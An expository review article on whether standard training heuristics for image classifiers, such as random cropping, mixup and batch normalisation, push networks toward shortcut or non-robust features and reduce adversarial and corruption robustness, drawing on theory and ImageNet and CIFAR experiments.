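# Do training methods that raise accuracy make neural networks rely on shortcuts and lose robustness?

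## The question and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "spider" or "salamander". Engineers train these networks with standard methods, called training heuristics, which they keep because the methods raise accuracy on benchmark test images. Researchers have asked whether these methods also make networks rely more on cues that people do not use, or that stop working outside the benchmark. In one small example from *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022), two common heuristics, mirror-image flipping and random cropping, raised accuracy on a set of animal photographs from 81% to 89%, but also made the networks more likely to output "spider" when the researchers laid a web over an image.

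It is not obvious that this counts as a fault. A web is decent evidence of a spider, and a person who sees one half-expects the other. Relying on the web can cause errors only when one appears without the other, and how much this matters depends on how often that happens and on what else the network uses. Judging such cases requires fairly exact terms, because the literature uses "robust", "feature" and "bias" in several senses.

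Almost all the evidence comes from image classification, and much of it from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The network usually tested is ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, which means it applies the same small filters at every position in an image.

### What the heuristics do

In ordinary training, a network processes a batch of images and outputs a probability for each class. A loss function measures how far those probabilities are from the correct labels, and an optimiser, usually some form of stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. A heuristic can change any part of this process, and a full set of these choices is called a training recipe.

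Data augmentation alters the training images. Horizontal flipping mirrors images at random, usually half the time. Random-crop augmentation cuts out a rectangle and resizes it to the full input size. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) gives the standard settings. The rectangle covers between 8% and 100% of the image's area, has a width-to-height ratio between 0.75 and 1.33, and is resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Since the area varies uniformly over that range, the average crop shows 54% of the image, and one crop in four shows less than 31%. The label stays the same, so a crop that shows only a patch of a dog's flank is still labelled "dog". The milder alternative, a centre crop, takes the same central region every time.

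Colour distortion randomly shifts brightness, contrast and hue, and sometimes removes colour altogether. Hermann and colleagues applied it to about half the images in each batch and tested blur and random noise in the same way. None of these operations moves or hides any part of the object, which is the main difference from cropping.

Image mixing changes the label along with the image. The method of *mixup* (2017) takes two training examples and blends them pixel by pixel:

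$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here $x$ stands for an image, $y$ for its label written as a list of class probabilities, and $\lambda$ for a random number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the method blends a cat image and a dog image into one image labelled "70% cat, 30% dog". A setting $\alpha$ controls how strong the blending tends to be, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero the method becomes ordinary training. The stated aim is to make the network's output change in a straight line between training examples. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) rewrites the procedure as ordinary training on modified examples with zero-mean random noise added to both image and label, which makes it more similar to older techniques than it appears.

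CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label by area, so a cat picture with a dog patch covering 30% of it is labeled 70% cat and 30% dog. Each region still looks like a photograph, but the patch interrupts the cat's outline. Label smoothing leaves the image unchanged and softens the target label. With a smoothing value of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the targets change from 1 to 0.9001 for the correct class and from 0 to 0.0001 for every other class. Pushing the network's confidence to 100% therefore no longer lowers the training loss.

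Batch normalisation changes the network itself. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, inserted a step that rescales the values inside the network during training:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

In this formula, $x$ is a value in one channel (the output of one filter), $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the mean and variance of that channel over the current batch, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In a convolutional network, the mean and variance are computed over all positions in all images in the batch. The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ along with its other weights, so it can undo the rescaling where that helps. Ioffe and Szegedy matched the accuracy of an existing ImageNet network in one fourteenth of the training steps, and then exceeded that accuracy.

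Batch normalisation works differently in training and testing, and the difference matters for robustness. During training, the output for one image depends on which other images share its batch. Suppose a channel has the value 8, and ignore $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\epsilon$. If the channel has mean 5 and standard deviation 1.5 across the batch, the normalised value is 2; if it has mean 7 and standard deviation 2, the normalised value is 0.5. At test time the network instead uses fixed statistics from the training data. If the stored mean is 6 and the stored standard deviation is 2, the value 8 always becomes 1, regardless of the other images. Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *Spooky Action at a Distance* that, in practice, the stored statistics come from a moving average over training batches. Layer, instance and group normalisation use the same formula but don't need stored statistics,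 because they take the mean and variance within a single image. Layer normalisation takes them over all channels, instance normalisation over one channel, and group normalisation over a group of channels.

The remaining heuristics act on the optimiser. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, and most recipes lower it as training goes on. Weight decay discourages very large weights by pulling every weight slightly towards zero at each step. A longer schedule means more epochs, or passes through the training set. Hermann and colleagues used 90 epochs as standard and 270 for their long run. These settings can change accuracy as much as an augmentation does. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes, Shah and colleagues got 93% with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 images, against 89% with a rate of 0.02 and batches of 1,024. A high rate and small batches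 make each step noisier, and the noise seems to help.

### How networks come to learn shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account of the problem. It sorts the decision rules a network could implement by where they fail. Many rules fail even on the training images. Some fit the training images but fail on new images from the same source, which is overfitting. A shortcut works on both sets of images, and so scores well on a benchmark, but fails when conditions change, whereas the rule the designers intended still works.

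Their toy example has only two classes, stars and moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these images well: the shape of the object, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A plain, fully connected network learned position. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing once the researchers varied the positions. Nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the right rule. Further tests on images with the old arrangement would not have revealed which rule the network had learned, so clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test images from the training distribution that a network classifies correctly) cannot settle the question.

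Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to opportunities in the data and to the way a network combines features into a decision. Architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation all affect which rule is easiest to learn. Cropping and colour distortion change the effective training data, label smoothing changes the target inside the loss, batch normalisation is part of the architecture, and the learning rate is part of the optimisation. There is therefore good reason to expect these heuristics to change what a network learns, but this doesn't establish whether they increase or reduce its reliance on shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues recommend augmentation to block shortcuts. Random rotation, for instance, makes an object's orientation useless as a cue. They also warn that the interactions between training method and architecture are poorly understood, and that strong claims hold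 only for simple cases.

### Shortcuts, spurious features and non-robust features

Writers often use these terms interchangeably, and a good deal of confusion follows.

A spurious feature is a cue that is correlated with the label in the data but isn't part of what the label means. For example, most photographs of cows show pasture, and networks that use the pasture misclassify cows on a beach. Similarly, a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise individual hospital systems, for example from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia rates differed between hospitals. Both cues are visible, and an invisible change to the image would not remove either of them. The term "spurious" describes the feature's relation to the label in the data, so a feature can be spurious whether or not a network uses it.

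A shortcut is a rule that a network actually uses, and it need not involve anything spurious. Elephant skin is a real property of elephants, but a rule that checks the skin and ignores the outline fails on unusual images. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a picture that had the shape of a cat and the texture of elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers.

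A non-robust feature is a cue that predicts the label but that a very small change to the input can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) demonstrated such cues in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They took an image, say of a dog, and added a change too faint for people to notice but large enough to make a standard network output another class, say "cat". They then labelled the image "cat" and did the same across the training set. The labels look wrong to a person, yet a new network trained only on these images classified unaltered test images with good accuracy. The faint changes must therefore have contained patterns that are associated with cats in real photographs. Such a pattern may well come from the animal itself, so it need not be spurious in the way pasture is.

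The same paper gives the formal definitions. Let there be two classes, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and let a feature $f$ be any function that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

Let $\Delta(x)$ be the set of changes that an attacker may make to $x$. The feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst of them:

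$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero and fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

For example, suppose the two classes are equally common and $f$ takes only the values $+1$ and $-1$, matching the label on 90 images out of 100. Its usefulness is then $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. If an attacker can flip $f$ on 10 of the 90 matching images, it still matches on 80 and misses on 20, so its robust usefulness is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. If the attacker can flip it on all 90, the robust usefulness is $-1$, because the feature then points to the wrong class on every image. Ordinary training does not distinguish these cases, because any feature that correlates with the label can lower its loss, and that loss does not include the worst case. Adversarial training includes it by computing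 the loss on the most damaging permitted version of each image.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions allow a non-robust feature to be made by mixing a robust, useful one with meaningless noise, which is not what the term is meant to describe. They also grant that attacks may succeed for reasons other than non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" only for attacks that exploit a weakness in one particular set of weights, without adding or removing any feature of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions the features themselves, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. A network's vulnerability to attack therefore does not by itself prove that it has learned non-robust features.

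### Kinds of robustness

"Robustness" covers at least five measurements.

| Kind | What differs from the ordinary test | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | An attacker changes each image slightly, within a stated limit, so as to cause an error | Accuracy on the changed images |
| Corruption robustness | Noise, blur, weather effects or compression degrade the images, regardless of the network | Accuracy across corruption types and strengths |
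| Robustness to distribution shift | The images come from another source, such as sketches in place of photographs | Accuracy on the new source |
| Worst-group robustness | Only the scoring: researchers split the test set into subgroups | Accuracy on the subgroup with the lowest score |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Some images belong to none of the classes in training | How well the network's confidence separates these images from the rest |

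The usual benchmark for corruption is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's test images. ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same 1,000 classes, is a common test of distribution shift. Researchers use worst-group accuracy because average accuracy can be high even when accuracy on a small group is low. If 95% of the test images show birds on their usual background and a network gets 98% of those right, it can score 40% on the remaining images and still average 95.1%.

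The term "out-of-distribution" can be confusing because it has two meanings. Many papers, including the one on shortcut learning, use it for any test on images from a changed source, where one of the network's classes is still correct. In out-of-distribution detection, the image belongs to none of the classes, and the network should flag it instead of labelling it.

A heuristic can raise one of these scores and lower another, and it can have mixed effects even within a single row of the table. In the texture study, Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs after repainting each one in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which destroys the original texture and largely keeps the shapes. This network beat the standard one on almost every kind of image distortion they tried, but did worse on blur. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared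 with 76.1% for the standard network. Hermann and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, also report that augmentation can improve robustness to one corruption while reducing it to another, and that resistance to one family of invisible changes does not guarantee resistance to another. The claim that a method "hurts robustness" therefore means little unless the test is specified.

### Shape bias

One measure of cue use turns up throughout this literature. Geirhos and colleagues introduced it with their texture study, using 1,280 cue-conflict images like the cat with elephant skin. Each image takes its shape from one of 16 everyday categories and its texture from another (in 80 of the images the two happen to match, and the analysis excludes those). The researchers map the network's output to the 16 categories and count:

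$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 conflict images, giving the shape category for 120 and the texture category for 480. Its shape bias is $120/600$, or 20%. The calculation excludes the other 400 answers, which match neither category. A second network with 30 shape answers, 120 texture answers and 850 answers that match neither would also score 20%, though it recognises few of the images.

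The discarded share is large in real networks. The baseline ResNet-50 of Hermann and colleagues chose the shape on 11.7% of images and the texture on 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5% and leaves about 40% of its answers uncounted. Hermann and colleagues therefore also report the two raw percentages, as "shape match" and "texture match". Readers need these to tell whether a rise in shape bias comes from more shape answers or only from fewer texture answers.

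People favor shape in these images much more than networks do. In the original study, 95.9% of the human answers that matched either cue matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50. The size of the gap depends partly on the images, since *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) argues that they contain disproportionately more texture than shape. The shortcut-learning paper notes that in medicine one may want a network to improve on the rule people use, so a gap between people and networks is not in itself a defect.

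### Three claims to keep apart

The worry about training heuristics is that a heuristic raises accuracy but changes which cues the network uses, and that this change reduces robustness. These three claims need different kinds of evidence. To test the claim about accuracy, it is enough to train the same network with and without the heuristic and compare scores on the ordinary test set. Testing the claim about cues requires an intervention, such as adding a web or swapping a texture, to see whether the output changes. The claim about robustness requires accuracy figures under a specified change of conditions, and a reason to attribute the loss to the new cues.

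In practice, accuracy, cue use and robustness can also change separately. Cue use can change while accuracy barely moves. Shah and colleagues cite Hermann and colleagues, who reported large differences in shape bias among ImageNet networks whose accuracy differs by less than one percentage point. Robustness could fall without any change in cues. A network with batch normalisation applies stored means and variances at test time, and if fog or blur shifts the values inside the network, the stored statistics no longer match them, whichever cues the network has learned.

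The spider-web experiment supports the first two claims for the networks tested. It provides no evidence for or against the third, because Shah and colleagues measured how much a web raised the networks' confidence in "spider" but did not count errors on webs without spiders or spiders without webs.

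## Theory: why higher accuracy can come from fragile cues, and when it need not

A training method could raise accuracy but reduce robustness in two ways. It could lead the network to rely on cues that are easy to reverse, or it could make the network's output more sensitive to small changes in the image, whichever cues the network uses. Researchers have built mathematical models of both possibilities, and also a model in which a common training method makes misleading cues harder to learn. The proofs concern invented data or very simple networks, so most of the disagreement is about whether the assumptions hold for photographs and the networks people train in practice.

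### Many weak cues and one strong cue

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe a task with two equally common classes, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Each example is a list of $d+1$ numbers:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

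The number $x_1$ is a strong cue that usually equals the label. The other $d$ numbers are weak cues, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean shifted slightly from zero toward the label.

If $p = 0.95$, $d = 900$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the strong cue alone gives 95% accuracy, while the sign of a single weak cue matches the label only 54% of the time. Averaging all 900 weak cues cancels most of their noise. The average still has a mean of 0.1 in the label's direction, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{900}$, or about 0.033. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

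Suppose an attacker can change every number by up to 0.2, a fifth of the noise in each weak cue. Shifting each weak cue by 0.2 against the label moves the mean of their average from 0.1 to $-0.1$, so the sign of the average matches the label only about 0.1% of the time. The strong cue is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a shift of 0.2 cannot change its sign, and a classifier that uses only this cue keeps its 95% accuracy. Each weak cue has a usefulness of about 0.1 and a robust usefulness of about $-0.1$, in the terms Ilyas and colleagues later introduced.

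Combining the two kinds of cue hardly helps. The most accurate classifier possible uses both, but the weak cues together carry so much more information that the strong cue changes the answer only when the weak cues' average is within about 0.016 of zero. This classifier gets about 99.95% of unaltered examples right, but less than 1% after the shift.

The same conflict applies to every classifier for this task. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier has an accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, its accuracy against an attacker who can shift each number by $2\eta$ is at most

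$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$ this is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

In 5% of the unaltered examples of class $-1$, the strong cue is wrongly $+1$ while the weak cues point to $-1$. After an attack, 95% of the examples of class $+1$ have the same combination of cues, because the attack makes their weak cues point to $-1$. No classifier can tell these two groups apart. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on only 1% of unaltered examples, so it can answer $+1$ on at most a fifth of the unaltered group. It therefore answers $+1$, the correct class, on at most a fifth of the attacked group, and a fifth of 95% gives the bound of 19%.

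This limit comes from the data distribution, so more training data would not remove it. When the weak cues are slightly stronger ($\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$) and $p$ is at most 0.975, Tsipras and colleagues show that ordinary training of a soft-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, gives over 99% accuracy on clean data but under 1% under attack, even with unlimited data. With adversarial training, the classifier instead relies on the strong cue, and its accuracy is $p$ both on clean data and under attack.

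The same pattern appears in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits simple enough for linear classifiers. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to features only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to features below a certain threshold of correlation. Training only on the features that correlate well with the label also produced a robust classifier, without adversarial training. Adding weaker features raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. This is a direct example of accuracy gained from fragile cues, though in a linear classifier on very simple images.

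The model doesn't include heuristics such as cropping, normalisation or a training schedule, so we can't tell from the theorem whether any of these moves a network towards weak cues. The theorem gives a reason to suspect methods that help a network collect many weak cues, but researchers still have to show that a given heuristic does this. The numbers also depend on the weak cues being independent. In photographs, neighbouring pixels vary together, and averaging cues that share their noise removes less of it, so the gain from weak cues could be much smaller than in the example.

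### Whether real images force a trade-off

Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assumed a task on which no classifier is both robust and very accurate. People seem to be both when they classify photographs, though the paper notes that they score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the assumption is false for standard image collections. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack limited to 0.031 can change each value by up to about 8 steps out of 255.

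| Data set | Usual attack size | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, these figures exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every row, the distances are more than twice the attack size, so an attacker cannot move two images of different classes to the same point.

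They then prove that this separation is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose possible images from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier picks the class of the nearest possible image. An attack of size less than $r$ leaves an image less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from all the others, so the answer stays correct. If the CIFAR-10 distance of 0.212 held for all possible images, this classifier would withstand attacks of up to 0.106, over three times the usual size, with no loss of accuracy.

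Moving an image by a distance $s$ also changes each score inside this classifier by at most $s/r$. The limit on the rate of change, here $1/r$, is called a Lipschitz constant. When a function's Lipschitz constant is small, a small change in its input cannot change its output much.

The proof covers all possible images, but the measurements cover only those in the data sets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that close pairs must be rare, since none turn up in the test sets. In high dimensions this is weaker evidence than it seems, because with many independent sources of noise almost any two points are far apart. If we drew 10,000 examples from the model of Tsipras and colleagues, with 900 weak cues each, every pair from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one cue. Robustness to an attack of 0.2 requires a difference of only 0.4, so the sample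 would pass the separation test. Yet by the theorem, no classifier can be both robust and highly accurate on new examples from the same source.

The separation result shows that the trade-off is not a general law, since it disappears whenever the classes are truly far apart. For real photographs, it is plausible but unproved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Even if such a classifier exists, training has to find it from a limited number of images.

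In practice, the networks Yang and colleagues trained still showed the trade-off. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on clean images and 0% on attacked ones, while adversarial training gave 83.5% and 43.5%. The adversarially trained network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but was much less robust on new images. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the trade-off to poor generalisation in current methods. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise identifies generalisation as the main difficulty in learning robust classifiers, and emphasises the amount of training data.

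This explanation matters for heuristics, many of which exist to improve generalisation. Yang and colleagues combined dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, with TRADES, a robust training method that penalises the network when a small change to an image alters its output. On SVHN, in one setting, adding dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. With ordinary training on the same data, dropout raised clean accuracy from 95.9% to 96.7%, but accuracy under attack fell from 2.7% to 1.5%. The effect of a heuristic on robustness can thus depend on the training objective. Better generalisation helps robustness when robustness is part of that objective, but there is no particular reason to expect it to help otherwise.

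### Augmentation changes what a network learns first

Augmentation changes the data a network learns from. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) analyses how this affects the order in which the network learns features. Its motivating example is again cows on pasture, where a network may learn to detect grass and memorise the few cows in deserts. Blurring the training images weakens the fine texture of the grass much more than it weakens the cow, so the cow becomes the easier feature to learn. The colour of the grass would need a separate augmentation. Similarly, if most of the cows face right, the network may learn right-facing cows and memorise the others. Mirror-flipping the images counters this by making both directions equally common.

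In their formal model, each input is a set of patches. One patch contains one of $K$ genuine features, which reveals the label, and another contains strong random noise. The network can fit a training image by learning its feature or by memorising its noise. Both give the right answer in training, but memorising noise does not help with new images because the noise is different in every image.

Which of these happens is a matter of speed. Every training image that contains feature $k$ pushes the network's weights in the same direction, so the network learns the feature at a rate that depends on $\rho_k$, the share of images containing it. Only one image out of $n$ pushes the network towards a given noise pattern, but strong noise gives a strong push. Leaving out constants, memorisation comes first when

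$$\rho_k \ll \frac{\sigma_\xi^{\,q}}{n}$$

where $\sigma_\xi$ is the strength of the noise and $q$, which is at least 3, depends on the network's activation function. Once the network fits an image well, that image contributes little to further learning. A feature that is too slow therefore tends to stay unlearned.

Suppose there are 10,000 images, with $\sigma_\xi = 6$ and $q = 3$. The threshold is $216/10{,}000$, or about 2.2%. If one feature appears in 91% of the images and nine others in 1% each, the network learns the common feature and memorises the remaining 900 images. An ideal augmentation that converts every feature into each of the others expands the data set to 100,000 images, with each feature in 10% of them, and lowers the threshold to about 0.2%. The network then learns all ten features before it can memorise the noise.

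Shen and colleagues prove that a two-layer convolutional network trained without augmentation reaches perfect training accuracy but is close to guessing on new images with rare features. In their example, half of all images have rare features, so the network misclassifies about a quarter of new images. They also prove that with augmentation, its error on new images is close to zero. The augmented network is also more robust to one kind of distribution shift, because it still works if the rare features become common.

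The argument for spurious features is a sketch, not a full proof. It treats a spurious pattern like noise that many images share, which the network learns at a rate that depends on how much more often the pattern appears in one class than in the other. If grass appears in 90% of cow pictures and 20% of the rest, that difference is 70 percentage points. An augmentation that makes the grass harder to detect slows its learning and gives the network more time to learn the genuine features.

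They tested this idea by planting a cue in CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs, which measure 32 by 32 pixels. The cue was a row of random values added to one colour channel, in the upper half of cat pictures and the lower half of dog pictures. They varied the share of training images that contained it, and tested a 20-layer network on images without it. All networks received images of 28 by 28 pixels, prepared in one of three ways:

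- a centre crop, with no augmentation
- a random crop, which shifts the whole picture, including the planted row
- a random shift of the planted row alone, by up to two pixels, followed by a centre crop

The row shift and the plain centre crop differ only in where the row appears, so comparing them isolates the effect of moving the cue. The row was originally at position 9 for cats and 22 for dogs, and shifting spread it over positions 5 to 9 and 18 to 22 in the smaller image. These ranges don't overlap, so the row's position still identified the class perfectly. But the cue was harder to learn, since the network had to recognise it in five positions for each class, and accuracy on clean test images improved. Random cropping could improve accuracy further, which Shen and colleagues attribute to its shifting useful features as well.

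When the rows were next to each other, at 15 and 16, shifting made the two ranges overlap almost completely. The cue then carried little information, so it is less surprising that test accuracy with augmentation stayed about the same for nearly every share of images containing the row.

This is the clearest theoretical reason to think that cropping can reduce reliance on shortcuts, but the effect depends heavily on the kind of cue. A planted row is useful because of its position, which cropping changes. A spider's web is recognisable anywhere in the picture, and a crop may well keep it while cutting off part of the spider. The theory is therefore compatible with the finding by Shah and colleagues that cropping and flipping strengthened the response to webs. Augmentation favours whichever features it leaves easy to learn, whether genuine or spurious.

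Two further experiments suggest that the balance of features in the data matters more than any general insensitivity to position. On CIFAR-10, once at least half of the 50,000 training images were independent photographs, filling the rest with augmented copies worked nearly as well as using new photographs. Most images then had at most one altered copy, which is hardly enough to teach a network to ignore position entirely. In a synthetic task, the researchers started with a balanced set in which the informative pixel could be in any of 15 positions, then added examples in which it was always in the same one. Although the added examples were correct, accuracy on a balanced test set stayed the same or fell, except when the noise was very strong.

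The theorems rest on narrow conditions. They assume a two-layer network, patches that each have far more dimensions than the square of the number of training images, and augmentation that balances the features perfectly, which no real crop or flip does. The analysis also stops when the network first fits all its training images with some margin. Shen and colleagues do not rule out that longer training would teach it the rare features too, which could change the balance between genuine and misleading cues.

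### Normalisation and sensitivity to small changes

Normalisation could reduce robustness by amplifying small changes to an image. Suppose the values in one channel have a standard deviation of 0.01 over a batch. Batch normalisation divides them by 0.01, which multiplies any change by 100. If an attacker can change a value by 0.005, the later layers receive a change of 0.5.

A network without normalisation could learn the same gain by making the weights that read this channel 100 times larger, and a network with normalisation could cancel the gain by learning a scale $\gamma$ of 0.01. The arithmetic therefore does not show that normalised networks are more sensitive. It does show that weight size is a weaker guide to sensitivity in them, because halving all the weights that feed a channel also halves the channel's standard deviation, which leaves the normalised values the same (apart from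 the effect of the small constant $\epsilon$). Weight decay and other methods that keep those weights small therefore put no direct limit on the gain.

Repeating this over many layers could produce a very large total gain. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) studied this in fully connected networks with random weights, before any training. Mean-field theory treats each layer as infinitely wide, so that random fluctuations between units average out and one can calculate how signals grow or shrink from layer to layer. The paper found that gradients, which measure how much the loss responds to a small change at a given layer, grow exponentially with depth in these networks. For example, growth of 20% per layer would multiply a gradient by about 9,000 over 50 layers.

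They identified batch normalisation itself as the cause of the growth. No choice of initial weight variance or activation function removes it, though activation functions closer to a straight line reduce it. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) cite this result in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* to support their argument that normalisation discards information. At the start of training, batch normalisation gives every unit the same mean and variance, which erases any information these held. In a deep linear network with random weights, they showed that two classes of points became mixed by the fourteenth layer with batch normalisation but stayed distinct without it.

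Both results concern untrained networks, and Yang, Pennington and colleagues found that the gradients at different layers became much closer in size after a single optimisation step. Their theory also leaves out skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and add it to the output. ResNet-50 has these connections throughout, and earlier work on networks of that type had concluded that batch normalisation improves the behaviour of gradients. Exploding gradients before training are therefore weak evidence of how a trained ResNet-50 responds to a slightly altered photograph.

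Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, prove a result that does not depend on random weights. They consider the largest factor by which a network $F$ can magnify the distance between two inputs, which is its Lipschitz constant:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(F) = \sup_{X\neq Y}\frac{\lVert F(X)-F(Y)\rVert}{\lVert X-Y\rVert}$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are whole batches, written as tables with one row per example and one column per channel. For every depth $m$, they show that one can choose weights for which

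$$\mathrm{Lip}(F_m) \ge C\,e^{cm}$$

where $C$ and $c$ are positive constants that don't depend on the depth. The weights in this construction are orthogonal, meaning that each layer only rotates or reflects its input and never stretches it. The basic version also has no activation function. Without normalisation, such a network would keep every distance exactly as it was, so all the magnification comes from the normalisation steps.

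This can happen with just two examples and two channels. In batch $Y$, both channels have the values $(1, 0)$ on the two examples. In batch $X$, one channel is $(1, 0)$ and the other is $(1, 0.001)$. Each layer rotates the channels by 30 degrees, so the new channels are $0.866a + 0.5b$ and $-0.5a + 0.866b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the old ones. The layer then divides each channel by its length, which is the simplified form of batch normalisation used in the main proof.

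For batch $Y$, the rotation gives $(1.366, 0)$ and $(0.366, 0)$, and normalisation turns both back into $(1, 0)$, so the batch stays the same however many layers follow. For batch $X$, the rotation gives about $(1.366, 0.0005)$ and $(0.366, 0.00087)$. Normalisation turns these into about $(1, 0.0004)$ and $(1, 0.0024)$, which doubles the difference between the channels from 0.001 to 0.002. The tangent of the angle between the channels doubles at every layer, and after ten layers they are about 46 degrees apart. The distance between the two batches grows from 0.001 to at least 0.5, a factor of 500 or more.

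Soleymani and colleagues call the underlying mechanism rank separation. The rank of a table is the number of independent directions it contains. Batch $Y$ has rank one because its channels are copies of each other, and rotating and rescaling columns cannot increase the rank. Batch $X$ has rank two but is close to a table of rank one. Suitable rotations followed by normalisation make its channels increasingly independent, until the result is far from every table of lower rank.

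Their general proof works the same way for any number of channels. It uses a measure of how evenly a table spreads over its directions. A theorem in *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (Meterez, Joudaki and colleagues, 2023) implies that a random rotation followed by normalisation increases this measure on average, so at least one rotation must increase it. The proof selects such a rotation at each layer. The starting batches are exponentially closer together for deeper networks, yet end up a fixed distance apart. Meterez and colleagues had also shown that gradients need not explode in linear networks when the input batch has full rank. The new theorem is consistent with theirs because it concerns batches very close to ones that lack full rank.

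Soleymani and colleagues show that, because of this magnification, the network with a suitable linear classifier added at the end can classify an input correctly by a clear margin and still misclassify it after an exponentially small change.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the worst case, for weights chosen to produce it. It does not imply that training finds such weights, or that most small changes have large effects. Soleymani and colleagues tested the second point in two-channel networks, choosing each layer's rotation by a search over angles. The specially constructed pairs of inputs moved apart exponentially with depth, as predicted. For randomly chosen pairs of nearby inputs, the magnification stayed nearly flat with depth, both at the median and at the 95th percentile. The theorem is still relevant to adversarial robustness, because an attacker looks for exceptional directions,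 but it gives much less reason to expect harm from ordinary noise.

The theorem differs from a working classifier in other ways too. It applies to networks that recalculate the normalisation for each batch, as they do in training. A deployed network normally uses stored statistics instead, which makes each normalisation step a fixed scaling and shift. That scaling can still have a large gain, but the theorem does not cover this case. Soleymani and colleagues extend the result to normalisation with mean subtraction and to networks with ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. For ReLU, they add 2 to every normalised value, which keeps all values positive, so the ReLU has no effect.

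Their image experiments test a looser prediction. A photograph's pixel grid is also a table of numbers, and most of its variation lies in a few directions. If rank separation matters in practice, noise that adds new directions to the grid should do more harm than equally strong noise that keeps the existing ones. The researchers tested both kinds of noise on CIFAR-10 images with a trained 56-layer residual network with batch normalisation, and on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) with small convolutional networks. Independent noise in each pixel, row or column reduced accuracy and confidence much more than noise within the image's own directions.

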